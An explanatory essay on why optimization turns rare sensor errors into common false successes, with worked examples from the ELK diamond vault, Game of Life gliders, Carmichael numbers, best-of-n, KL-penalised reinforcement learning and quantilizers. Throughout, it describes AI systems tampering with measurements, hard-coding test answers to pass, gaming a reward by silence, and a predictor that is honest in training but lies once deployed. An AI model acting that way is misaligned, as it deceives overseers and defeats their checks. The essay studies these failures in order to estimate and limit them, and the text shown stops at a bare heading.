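# Why optimization makes rare sensor errors common, and how to estimate their rate

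## Why search can find plans that only look successful

An optimizer picks the options with the best score, and the score usually stands in for something harder to observe. Every such score is sometimes wrong. Errors too rare to matter among ordinary cases can be common among the cases an optimizer picks, because it selects high scores whether or not they are correct. Machine learning researchers know this problem from images that fool classifiers, and economists know it from Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistic stops being a reliable measure once people use it as a target. Anyone who relies on an optimizer therefore needs to estimate how often its good-looking results are false.

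*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the standard example, in which a machine learning system operates a vault full of actuators to protect a diamond from thieves. A learned predictor takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge some of these predictions, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and a planner searches for the action sequence whose predicted footage the second model rates highest. Many sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One that ends with a diamond on the screen may have stopped the thief, but it may instead have put a fake on the pedestal or fed the camera a false picture.

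If nobody has interfered with a vault, its three sensors will hardly ever all report a diamond that is gone. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up from the Alignment Research Center, which introduced the vault example, explains why. To show a diamond, the cameras must produce a particular arrangement of millions of pixels, from matching angles, and the object must stay the same from one moment to the next. A broken camera shows static or a black screen. Even if each sensor falsely reported a diamond on one night in a thousand, all three would do so together on only one night in a billion, provided their faults were independent.

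That figure describes nights, but the owner needs one for plans that a planner chose for their readings. If a planner evaluates a trillion plans and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving a false result, about a thousand of them will give one. The planner also discards every plan with a bad reading, which removes nearly all of the ordinary cases that made false results look rare. The remaining plans either protect the diamond or only appear to, and against a skilled thief, plans that protect it may be scarce too. Most planners also keep what raised the score and vary it instead of drawing plans at random, so a plan that fools one camera can become the starting point for a plan that fools both, without both failures having to arise by chance at once.

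### Terms and notation

A sensor is anything whose reading we use as a proxy for the fact that matters, such as the vault camera, a software test or a human rating. A pass occurs when all the sensors report the wanted result. In the vault, that means both cameras show a diamond and the plate registers its weight. It is a true pass if the diamond is there and a false pass if it is not. The Alignment Research Center lists three ways a pass can happen in the vault: nobody tries to steal the diamond, somebody tries and the defenses hold, or somebody tampers with the sensors. Only tampering gives a false pass, but the readings can be identical in all three cases.

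Whole numbers illustrate the remaining terms more clearly than diamonds because we can count every case. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses the Fermat test for prime numbers. If n is prime, then for every smaller number a, aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. In this example, the test is the sensor and primality is the fact of interest. The false passes are the Carmichael numbers, a few composite numbers that also satisfy the condition for every a.

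The natural distribution, P, gives the probabilities of situations or plans before anyone selects them for their readings. Suppose P gives equal probability to each of the 9,999 whole numbers from 2 to 10,000. These include 1,229 primes, which pass the test correctly, and seven Carmichael numbers, which pass it falsely. If F is the set of false passes, P(F) is about 0.07%, and the false share, the fraction of passes that are false, is about 0.6%. With so few false passes, most people would trust the test.

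The optimized distribution, Q, gives the probability of each result of a search for good readings. Suppose we search for a number above 5 that passes the test and ends in 5. No prime qualifies, since all such numbers are divisible by 5. The search can return only 1,105 or 2,465, which are both Carmichael numbers, so Q(F) is 1. The ratio of Q(F) to P(F), called the multiplier, is about 1,400. The test is as accurate as before, but the search has added a requirement that primes cannot meet and some false passes can. The Alignment Research Center expects the same problem wherever an added requirement is rare among the true cases and common among the others.

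KL divergence measures how far Q has moved from P. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from Q, of the natural logarithm of Q(x)/P(x), measured in nats. If the search returns 1,105 and 2,465 equally often, each has gone from a probability of 1/9,999 to 1/2, and the divergence is ln(4,999.5), or about 8.5 nats. The divergence is the same for a search that returns the two largest passing numbers up to 10,000, 9,967 and 9,973, equally often, but both of those are prime. The divergence alone therefore does not determine how Q(F) relates to P(F). Someone who has measured a low error rate on ordinary cases must also know what the search was selecting for to tell whether that rate still holds after a search.

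If P(F) were exactly zero, choosing among natural plans would be safe, because selection can only return a plan that had some chance of being drawn. But observing no tampering does not show that P(F) is zero. As the Alignment Research Center points out, tampering may have some probability on a training distribution even when the training set contains no example of it.

### Three literatures on the same problem

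Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would cause an error. On two small networks for handwritten digits, such changes caused an error on every image, while random noise of larger average size caused none. In the notation above, P(F) under the noise was too small to detect and Q(F) was 1. The sensor here is the classifier, and the searcher is normally an attacker who knows the right answer, wants the network to miss it, and searches among images close to the original. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only submit inputs and see the output. It reports that recent black-box methods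 typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The search doesn't have to be mathematical. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial ones, which attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping and blurring.

Planners can produce adversarial examples without an attacker. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tests planners that search against a world model, a learned network that predicts where a sequence of actions will lead. In one task, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and samples again around those, for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues executed the current plan in the simulator after every round. The success rate peaked at 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after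 30 and 28% after 60. Predicted cost fell throughout the first 30 rounds. The planner solved 122 of the problems in at least one round, but its plan after round 30 failed on 64 of those.

A plan can score well under the model because it works or because the model's prediction is wrong. A longer search can find more plans of the second kind, but it does not always do so. Of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tried, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. The other six lost at most 8%, and two of those lost none.

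Some planners follow the world model's gradient instead of sampling. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) reports that these planners have trouble because their action sequences drive the model into regions it rarely or never encountered in training. This closely resembles extremal Goodhart, one of four ways that optimizing a measure breaks its link to the goal in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's searcher only sets a threshold and accepts every state whose measured value reaches it. Q is then P restricted to the accepted states, and nobody has to alter an input or know the sensor's weaknesses.

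Suppose the real benefit of a dose x is x − x²/100, and someone who has only seen doses up to 5 uses x as the measure of benefit. Within that range, the error is at most 0.25. But a search over doses up to 100 for the highest reading picks 100, where the real benefit is zero. In other cases the sensor itself changes behavior, like a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. These extremal failures occur at exceptional readings, unlike adversarial images, which can be almost identical to ordinary photographs.

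In measurement tampering, a plan acts on the sensors or on what they detect. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for an AI system that manipulates several measurements to create the illusion of a good result. Its test cases include a vault written in Python whose reporting functions still report a diamond after it has been removed. The Alignment Research Center sketches a version with a robot on a grid, in which a plan falsely passes by putting diamond-colored objects in front of both cameras and something of the right weight on the plate. The search covers actions in the world, including some that affect the sensors, but the planner can foresee a false pass only if its model predicts the sensors well.

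In the experiment with the two rooms, the world model predicted the wrong outcome, and a single run in the simulator exposed the mistake. In the vault, by contrast, the predictor is right that the cameras will show a diamond, so the owner can't discover the theft by carrying out the plan and looking at the screens. The owner can discover it only through an audit, an expensive check that doesn't rely on the sensors whose readings the planner optimizes.

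### Chance, blind exploitation and deception

False passes also differ in how much information a system needs to produce them, and anyone who estimates their rate without accounting for this may sample the wrong cases. Chance errors occur without any search. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a detector for squares occasionally fires because four unrelated lines happen to fall in the right places. In the same group's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, two sensors that normally respond to the same passing object occasionally respond to two different ones. These errors occur at their natural rate, which a large enough sample of ordinary cases reveals.

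Mistaking 1,105 for a prime can be a chance error or a blind exploit, depending on how the number was found. It is a chance error if someone draws the number at random. But a search for numbers that end in 5 and pass the test was bound to return 1,105 or 2,465, even though nothing in the search represents the difference between a prime and a Carmichael number. Tian and colleagues found a similar limitation in their planners. On problems that the planner had already solved, they tested whether the predicted cost could separate later plans that failed from later plans that still worked. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Predicted cost scored 0.51 on the two-room task and 0.55 on a task with a robot arm and a cube, and no other measure computed from the model's predictions scored above 0.63.

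Researchers disagree about whether a more capable system could be this blind. Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor which correctly foresees a faked camera view must have taken the faking into account, because it could not otherwise have predicted what the camera would show. The Alignment Research Center, writing later about the Fermat test, is less sure. A system might predict passes accurately without being able to distinguish the two ways they come about. The author calls this situation "extremely weird" but does not rule it out. One proposed safeguard is to harden the sensors until randomly generated actions can no longer fool them, which would make P(F) very small. But the same author notes that any planner that proposes coherent actions tends to raise the probability of successful tampering along with the probability of doing the task.

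To deceive, a system must represent the wanted result as absent and choose its plan because the people reading the sensors will believe the result is present. The Alignment Research Center describes a predictor that answers accurately throughout training because it has concluded that it must do so to survive, then deliberately gives false answers once it is in use. Manheim and Garrabrant have a separate category, adversarial Goodhart, for cases in which another agent pursues its own goals. Deception makes the error rate harder to estimate because the rate may depend on whether the system believes it is being tested. A blind search should make the same mistakes in the laboratory as outside it if the problems are similar and the search runs equally long, but we can't rely on this with a deceptive system.

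Extra sensors may not help much either. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* points out that a system could look for them and tamper with any it finds. It claims only that such failures are possible and does not estimate how probable they are. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a newer statement of the group's agenda, accepts samples as evidence about the natural distribution but considers them much weaker evidence about a model. Its reason is that training has heavily optimized the model's parameters to look good to us, "and quite possibly to fool us", while nobody has optimized nature's parameters.

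One can estimate Q(F) by starting with the natural rates of false and true passes, then working out how much selection and guided search multiply each. Sensors that fail together raise the natural rate of false passes, and when that rate is too small to observe, one has to estimate it with rare-event methods. The last step is to apply the estimate to the plans the optimizer actually returns and check it with audits.

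## Comparing the rate of false success with the rate of real success

Suppose a planner draws plans independently from a fixed distribution. Each plan has a probability c of passing falsely, which is P(F) in the notation above, and a probability t of passing truly. The rest fail. Among N plans there will be about cN false passes and tN true ones, so the false share is

c / (c + t).

Most planners stop at the first plan that passes instead of collecting them all, but the share of false passes is the same. To stop at draw k with a false pass, the planner must draw k − 1 failures and then a false pass, which has probability (1 − c − t)^(k−1) × c. Summing over every k gives c/(c + t) again. If we know the planner stopped at draw k, the probability that its plan is a false pass is also c/(c + t), whether k is 3 or 3 million. A longer search is more likely to end in a pass, but its length doesn't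 change the probability that the pass is false.

For a search of this kind, Q(F) is simply the false share. Dividing it by c gives a multiplier of 1/(c + t), which is also the average number of draws the planner needs. True passes have the same multiplier, so discarding the failures makes both kinds of pass more common and leaves their ratio alone. (A search that ranks the passes by a graded score can change the ratio, because one kind may tend to score higher.)

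In the vault, c was one in a billion. If one plan in a thousand really protects the diamond, about one pass in a million is false, so the owner has little to worry about. Against a much better thief, perhaps only one plan in a trillion protects it. The planner then needs about a billion draws to find a pass, and 99.9% of the passes it finds are false. The sensors are equally reliable in both cases, and an owner who has measured only c can't tell which case applies.

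### Gliders and coincidences

An example from the Alignment Research Center lets us follow both rates. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that a fixed rule updates at every step. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that, in empty space, reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. Scientists who can't see the grid have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its own cell is alive. A glider that crosses A reaches B 100 steps later, so the scientists look for cases where B fires 100 steps after A. They count each such case as a pass, and the result they want is that a single glider traveled from A to B.

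Each sensor fires on 0.1% of timesteps. If the firings were independent, the pattern would occur on 0.1% × 0.1%, or 0.0001%, of timesteps. The scientists see it on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. So the rate of false success, c, is about 0.0001%, the rate of real success, t, is about 0.0099%, and about 1% of the passes are coincidences.

Suppose the scientists add a requirement that makes real gliders 1,000 times rarer without changing the rate of coincidences. For example, they might count only occasions when the space between the sensors is full of live cells. Debris usually destroys a glider, so few would get through, but two unrelated firings don't need a clear path. Then t falls to 0.0000099% while c stays at 0.0001%, and the false share is about 91%.

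The scientists could get a hint of this from the pass rate. Before the new requirement, they saw a pass about every 10,000 steps, and afterward they saw one about every 910,000. Passes therefore became about 91 times rarer, but they would have become 1,000 times rarer if only gliders had produced them. If the scientists had an independent reason to expect the larger fall, they could infer that something other than gliders was producing most of the remaining passes.

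More generally, if a requirement keeps a fraction x of the true passes and a fraction y of the false ones, it multiplies the ratio of false to true passes by y/x. Here x is 1/1,000 and y is 1, so the ratio goes from 1:99 to about 10:1. Even a strict requirement doesn't change the share of passes that are false if it keeps the same fraction of both kinds, though it does make the search longer.

The 1% figure assumes that every pass is either a coincidence or a glider, because we found t by subtracting the expected coincidences from the observed passes. But the sensors can also agree for a shared reason that isn't a glider. The Alignment Research Center mentions the acorn, a small pattern that expands and might set off both sensors, and gives it an illustrative rate of 0.000001%. At that rate, acorns initially account for one pass in 10,000. If a requirement made gliders 1,000 times rarer without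 affecting acorns, there would be one acorn for every ten gliders.

One can also estimate t from the mechanism. The same essay calculates that about 0.004% of random starting grids contain the five cells of a glider. With that value for t, the false share before the new requirement would be 2.4% instead of 1%. The calculation leaves out gliders that form later, which may well account for the rest of the observed passes, but in this story the scientists can't look at the grid to check.

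### Prime numbers and the Fermat test

With prime numbers, we can count the true and false passes instead of assuming their rates. The Fermat test checks whether aⁿ leaves a remainder of a when divided by n. Repeated squaring makes each trial fast, even if n has hundreds of digits. In practice, one tries only a few values of a, called bases, and a composite number may pass with some bases and fail with others. *Advances in Tabulating Carmichael Numbers* (Shallue and Webster, 2024) gives the example of 341, which is 11 × 31 but passes with base 2. It fails with base 3, since 3³⁴¹ leaves a remainder of 168 instead of 3.

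Trying more bases doesn't expose a Carmichael number. A composite number n is a Carmichael number exactly when no prime divides it twice and, for every prime p that divides it, p − 1 divides n − 1. The smallest is 561. V. Šimerka found the first seven, all those below 10,000, in 1885.

A prime passes because it has no smaller factors. 1729, which is 7 × 13 × 19, also passes, because subtracting 1 from each of its factors gives 6, 12 and 18, which all divide 1728. Since 7 is prime, a⁶ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 7 unless a is a multiple of 7. So does a¹⁷²⁸, which is a⁶ raised to the power 288. The same argument works for 13 and 19, so a¹⁷²⁸ leaves 1 on division by 1729, and a¹⁷²⁹ leaves a. If a is a multiple of one of the three primes, both a and a¹⁷²⁹ leave 0 on division by that prime, so 1729 still passes.

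The share of passes that are false is much smaller for larger numbers than the 0.6% found below 10,000. *Algorithms for Carmichael Numbers* (Shallue and Webster, 2026) reports 308,279,939 Carmichael numbers below 10²⁴. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes in that range, so fewer than two passes in 100 trillion are false.

If the search is for a multiple of 7 greater than 7, no prime qualifies, so t is zero, as it was for numbers ending in 5. The Carmichael numbers 1729, 2821, 6601 and 8911 are the only ones below 10,000 that qualify, so a search through all 1,427 candidates in that range will find four passes, all of them false. Searching larger numbers doesn't help, even though the test is much more reliable there on random inputs. Pinch, in *The Carmichael numbers up to 10^18*, found 133,380 Carmichael numbers that are multiples of 7, and there are still no primes among the candidates. Allowing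 7 itself barely changes this. Someone who drew random multiples of 7 below 10,000 until one passed would get 7 a fifth of the time and a Carmichael number otherwise.

A requirement can raise the ratio of false passes to true ones without excluding all the true ones. Of the 585,355 Carmichael numbers below 10¹⁷ in Pinch's tables, 99% leave a remainder of 1 on division by 12, compared with about a quarter of primes. Someone who wanted a prime of that form would lose three-quarters of the true passes and almost none of the false ones, so the ratio would rise nearly fourfold. The change is harmless in this range because the ratio starts at about two in ten billion, but few people would guess from the requirement alone that it favored Carmichael numbers.

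So a test can be nearly perfect on random inputs and useless for a particular search. The example is about whole numbers, and plans for guarding a vault may behave differently. Mathematicians also have better tests. To check for a multiple of 7, one can divide by 7. When the factors are unknown, one can use the Miller-Rabin test, which checks square roots of 1. If n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1. Dividing 2¹⁰⁸ by 1729 leaves 1, but dividing its square root, 2⁵⁴, leaves 1065, which is neither 1 nor 1728, so 1729 can't be prime.

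No composite number passes Miller-Rabin for all bases, so someone with this test can make false passes as rare as they like by trying enough random bases. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges this but doubts that it is very reassuring. Mathematicians had the Fermat test for many years before anyone found a stronger one in the 1970s, and a learning algorithm that discovered the Fermat test might not discover the stronger tests. It is an open question whether there is always an efficient way to tell two causes of a pass apart.

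### When someone else proposes the candidates

Cryptographic software finds large primes much as the planner in the formula finds plans. *Average Case Error Estimates of the Strong Lucas Test* (2023) describes the usual procedure, in which a program draws random odd numbers of a fixed length and returns the first that passes a set number of Miller-Rabin rounds, each with a random base. An odd composite passes any one round with probability at most 1/4. This doesn't imply that at most a quarter of the numbers that pass one round are composite, a mistake Lichtman and Pomerance (2016) warn against in *Improved error bounds for the Fermat primality test on random inputs*.

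Near 2⁵⁰⁰, about one odd number in 173 is prime. If every composite there passed a quarter of the time, c would be about 0.249 and t about 0.006, and by the formula 98% of the passes would be false. The bound of 1/4 limits how often a composite passes, but the false share also depends on how many composites there are for each prime. The procedure works because nearly all large composites pass far less often than the bound allows. A random 500-bit number that passes even one round is almost certainly prime.

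Lichtman and Pomerance prove upper limits on the false share for a random odd number and one random base in the weaker Fermat test. The share is at most 2.4% for numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, 0.01% up to 2²⁰⁰ and about four in ten million up to 2³⁰⁰. Their proof combines an upper bound on passes from composites with a lower bound on passes from primes. An estimate for plans likewise needs an upper bound on false successes and a lower bound on real ones.

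These guarantees assume that the numbers are random. *Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018) examines primality testing when the numbers come from a possibly malicious party, such as a server in some encryption protocols. OpenSSL, a cryptographic library, documented an error probability below 2⁻⁸⁰. Its default number of Miller-Rabin rounds was based on estimates for random inputs, which need fewer rounds as they get longer. Albrecht and colleagues constructed 2,048-bit composites that the default test accepted one time in sixteen.

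If an attacker submits only composites, t is zero and every number the library accepts from that attacker is a false pass. More rounds would lower c, so the attacker would need more attempts, but every accepted number would still be a false pass. Albrecht and colleagues point out that if an application silently rejects bad values, the attacker can keep sending new ones until it accepts one, which takes sixteen attempts on average when c is one in sixteen. The defender therefore has to make c so small that the attacker runs out of attempts first. The paper recommends the Baillie-PSW test, which combines one Miller-Rabin round with a different type of test. No composite is known to pass it, though there is no proof that none exists.

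### Estimating the two rates for a real search

To apply the formula, one has to define the pass and the wanted result precisely enough that an auditor could classify any pass as a real or a false success. For example, the Alignment Research Center would not say that a glider traveled from A to B if it crossed A and ran into debris that happened to produce a new glider heading for B. It is less sure about a glider that hits one piece of debris, starts to fall apart, and recovers when it hits a second. If such unclear cases are common, the decision about how to count them can change the false share more than any measurement error.

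The rates must also be measured on the distribution that the candidates come from. For a vault, these are the plans that the planner generates before it checks their predicted readings. Ordinary nights are a different population. For OpenSSL, the candidates are random odd numbers in one use and composites chosen by an attacker in another, and the same test is reliable only for the random numbers. If the planner learns from earlier readings, the distribution changes during the search, and rates measured at the start may no longer hold.

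The direct method is to draw plans from this distribution, run the sensors and audit every pass. If N plans produce f false passes and s true ones, c is about f/N, t is about s/N, and the false share of passes is f/(f + s). The share alone is enough if the search will continue under the same conditions. Predicting how long a search will take, or what will happen if t falls and c does not, requires the separate rates. A sensor's specification usually gives neither rate. It may give the fraction of bad plans that pass, in which case c is that fraction multiplied by the fraction of plans that are bad.

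Rates averaged over different tasks can mislead badly. Suppose a model writes patches for software bugs, and a test suite is the sensor. On nine bugs out of ten, 20% of its patches fix the bug, and 0.2% pass only because they hard-code the expected answers to the test cases. On the tenth, which is harder, 0.01% of patches fix the bug and 0.2% still pass this way. If the model writes one patch for each bug, 1.1% of the passes are false. If it keeps writing patches for each bug until one passes, 10.4% are false. The share rises because 95% of passes on hard bugs are false, and hard bugs supply almost none of the passes in the first case but a tenth of them in the second.

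The length of the search is informative here because an easy bug takes about five attempts and a hard one about 480. A patch that passed only after several hundred attempts almost certainly belongs to a hard bug and is probably false. The earlier result still holds for each bug separately, but anyone with a mixed set of tasks should estimate the rates task by task, or at least group the tasks by how often attempts pass.

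The last step is to ask how each requirement the search imposes affects the two rates. A time limit on the patched program may rule out most real fixes of a slow algorithm, while a patch that only returns stored answers runs instantly. A limit on the length of the patch could have the same effect. Adding test cases that the model has not seen has the opposite effect, because a real fix should still pass and stored answers will not. With enough audited passes of both kinds, one can check what fraction of each would have met a proposed requirement, then multiply the ratio of false to true passes by the fraction for false passes divided by the fraction for true passes. If none of the audited true passes would have met the requirement, the sample gives only an upper limit on the new t, and the false share could be as high as 100%.

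## How much choosing the best of many plans multiplies a rare error

Searching longer can raise the share of false passes an optimizer returns if it grades its plans and keeps the best one, but not if it stops at the first plan that passes. Suppose one software patch in ten fixes a bug, and one in 10,000 passes the tests only by returning stored answers, which is a false pass. If the optimizer stops at the first patch that passes, 0.1% of the patches it returns are false passes. Now suppose it writes 1,000 patches and keeps the fastest one that passes. If patches that return stored answers always run fastest, it returns a false pass whenever the 1,000 include one, which happens 9.5% of the time.

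For several common selection methods, we can calculate the most that selection can raise the probability of an error above its natural value, e. For false passes, e is the rate c from the previous section.

### Keeping the best of n

Best-of-n draws n plans independently from the natural distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. It can return an error only if at least one of the n plans is an error. All n avoid it with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, so if E is the error,

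Q(E) ≤ 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

The right-hand side is at most ne, and very close to ne when ne is small, so the multiplier is at most n. If an error has a natural probability of one in a billion, best-of-64 returns it at most 64 times in a billion. For best-of-n to return it half the time, n would have to be about 693 million.

Best-of-n reaches this limit only if the errors outscore everything else. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the full distribution of the chosen plan. Let u be the fraction of natural plans that score no higher than a given plan. The best of n plans ranks at or below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. If no single plan is very probable, best-of-n multiplies the frequency of plans at rank u by the derivative of uⁿ, which is n·uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 16, this multiplier is 16 at the very top of the ranking,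 about 1 at the 83rd percentile and 0.0005 at the median. An error at the 90th percentile becomes about three times as common with n = 16, but about 12 times rarer with n = 64, so it is worth checking where known errors rank before assuming the worst case.

The limit of n also applies to a score's mean squared error. If this error is ε² on natural plans, it is at most nε² on the plans that best-of-n returns, so the average overestimate is at most √n·ε. For a score between 0 and 1 with ε = 0.01, that limit is 0.08 at n = 64, but at n = 10,000 it is 1, which guarantees nothing. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that in some problems the loss grows with √n, up to logarithmic factors.

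### Reweighting plans by their scores

Reinforcement learning changes a model's probabilities to raise its average score, often with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A common objective is the average score minus β times the KL divergence of the trained distribution Q from the natural distribution P. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one plan to another can't raise this objective, so r(x) − β·ln(Q(x)/P(x)) must be the same for every plan x, where r(x) is the plan's score. Q(x) is therefore proportional to P(x)·exp(b·r(x)), where the strength b is 1/β.

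If all other plans have the same score and the error scores d higher, this multiplies the odds of the error by exp(bd):

Q(E) = e·exp(bd) / (1 − e + e·exp(bd)).

For an error with e = 10⁻⁹, the probability is 0.002% when bd is 10, 0.3% when it is 15, 50% when it is about 20.7, and 98.6% when it is 25. If d is 1, cutting the penalty β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the probability from 0.002% to 33%. An audit of 10,000 outputs at β = 0.1 would probably find no errors, so it would give little warning of the error rate at β = 0.05.

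The formula assumes that no plan that truly succeeds scores as high as the error. If a fraction t of natural plans truly succeed and score equally high, reweighting raises the probability of both by the same factor, and the error's probability can't exceed e/(e + t), the false share from the previous section, however large b becomes. Training may also stop well short of the optimum. A run that samples a million responses has only a 0.1% chance of producing a one-in-a-billion error, unless earlier updates have made that error more likely.

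### What KL divergence can tell us

KL divergence limits how far any method can raise an error. Sorting all outcomes into two groups, errors and everything else, can't increase the divergence. So if p is the error's probability after optimization,

KL ≥ p·ln(p/e) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − e)).

Raising an error's probability from 10⁻⁹ to one half therefore takes at least about 9.7 nats. In the example with two scores, exponential reweighting takes exactly this minimum, because it leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged.

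For best-of-n, averaging the logarithm of n·uⁿ⁻¹ over the selected plans gives a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n. This reaches 9.7 nats when n is about 43,000, but the error's probability rises only to about 0.00004. Reweighting with the same divergence puts half of all the probability on the error, because it moves probability only there, while best-of-n moves it up the whole ranking. The KL divergence alone therefore doesn't determine how common the error becomes.

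Beirami and colleagues show that the formula for best-of-n divergence is an upper bound, although much of the literature had treated it as exact. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, as with long texts.

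A small divergence isn't much reassurance either. Raising an error's probability from one in a billion to 1% takes only 0.15 nats. Best-of-2 has a larger divergence, up to 0.19 nats, but can at most double the error rate. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that making a rare output with natural probability e appear a fraction α of the time takes about α·ln(α/e) nats. They searched for a text that a reward model would score highly and found one whose natural probability was about exp(−1340). Producing it 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The KL penalty is a real obstacle in that case only because the text is so improbable.

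Other divergences restrict the multiplier more tightly. Rényi divergences give more weight to large multipliers as their order increases, and in the limit they equal the logarithm of the largest one. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound for best-of-n that becomes ln n in this limit, matching the maximum multiplier of n. Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, which depends on the square of the multiplier. In the best distribution, a plan's multiplier is then proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, instead of growing exponentially with the score. For scores between 0 and 1 and a penalty coefficient of 0.05, no plan becomes more than about 21 times as probable. A KL penalty with the same coefficient can allow a factor of nearly 485 million.

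### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a method that limits the multiplier directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a program that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't take into account whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, ranks plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighting each plan by its natural probability.

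The quantilizer divides the probability of every plan in the top fraction q by q and sets the probability of every other plan to zero. Q(E) is therefore at most e/q, even if all the errors are in the top fraction. With q = 1%, an error probability of one in a billion rises to at most one in ten million. The KL divergence of this quantilizer is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and another distribution with the same divergence could raise the error probability to 25%.

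A 1% quantilizer and best-of-100 both have a maximum multiplier of 100, but the quantilizer's plans rank at the 99.5th percentile on average, while best-of-100's rank at about the 99th. No distribution with the same limit on every plan's multiplier has a higher average score, because the quantilizer gives the best plans as much probability as the limit allows. Drawing 10,000 plans and choosing at random among the best 100 approximates the quantilizer, but takes a hundred times as many draws as best-of-100. *When to use quantilization* points out that a system that settles on a single plan has no comparable guarantee, even if it subtracts a penalty for unusual plans, because that one plan may contain all the hidden harm.

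The guarantee applies to whole plans. If an agent instead picks from the top 12.5% of actions at each step, the maximum multiplier is 8 after one step, 64 after two and more than a billion after ten.

The same limit applies to true passes, which is the method's main drawback. Against the skilled thief, only one plan in a trillion protected the diamond, so a 1% quantilizer would choose such a plan at most once in ten billion attempts. To succeed reliably, it would need a q of about one in a trillion, and the guarantee would then no longer limit how often it returns a one-in-a-billion error. Quantilizers suit tasks in which good plans are already fairly common. If one plan in a thousand works and q is also one in a thousand, the quantilizer can succeed nearly every time while returning a one-in-a-billion error at most once in a million attempts.

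*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a lower bound on a quantilizer's true performance. If natural plans have an average hidden loss of k, meaning harm that the score leaves out, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus k/q. With k = 0.001, the possible loss is 0.01 at q = 10% but 1 at q = 0.1%. The bound assumes that plans are never better than their scores. If they can be much better as well as much worse, k may be small only because large hidden benefits cancel large hidden harms, and selection could discard the benefits while keeping the harms. Only imitating the natural distribution then has a guarantee.

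Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games with misleading scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers had better true performance than the reinforcement learners in all three games. A 1% quantilizer was also substantially better at hopping than plain imitation of human players, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including the only one that met the conditions of the guarantee.

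### When the natural distribution is not safe

A quantilizer only limits how much more common tampering becomes. If 2% of natural plans tamper with the sensors, a 1% quantilizer may return only plans that do. The usual suggestion is to take the natural distribution from people, who seldom tamper, but in practice the optimizer starts from a model that imitates them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that the difference between people and their imitator can make a KL penalty fail, and the argument also applies to quantilizers. An imitator with limited data can't rule out every action that a person would never take, so it has to give such actions some probability, especially simple behavior in unfamiliar situations. An optimizer can then amplify that probability.

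Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation and rewarded it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. The same language model, Mixtral, played the student and served as the natural distribution. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a divergence budget of 20 nats per conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, so that the student said nothing either. With 10 nats it did this less consistently. Most of the divergence came at the start, because silence was easy to predict once it had begun. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better than those of the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

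A plan that takes 10 nats to make certain has a natural probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the imitator but more than 10 nats from the people the imitator copied.

Cohen and colleagues respond by proposing a more cautious imitator. It considers every model of the demonstrator that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true model is among them, no action gets more probability than the demonstrator would give it. The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that these requests become rare over time. However, nobody can yet compute this imitator for a realistic task,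 and Cohen and colleagues have no experiments with it. The limit on e/q still holds for ordinary imitators, but one has to measure e on the imitator's own plans instead of assuming that it matches the human rate.

### How strongly current systems search

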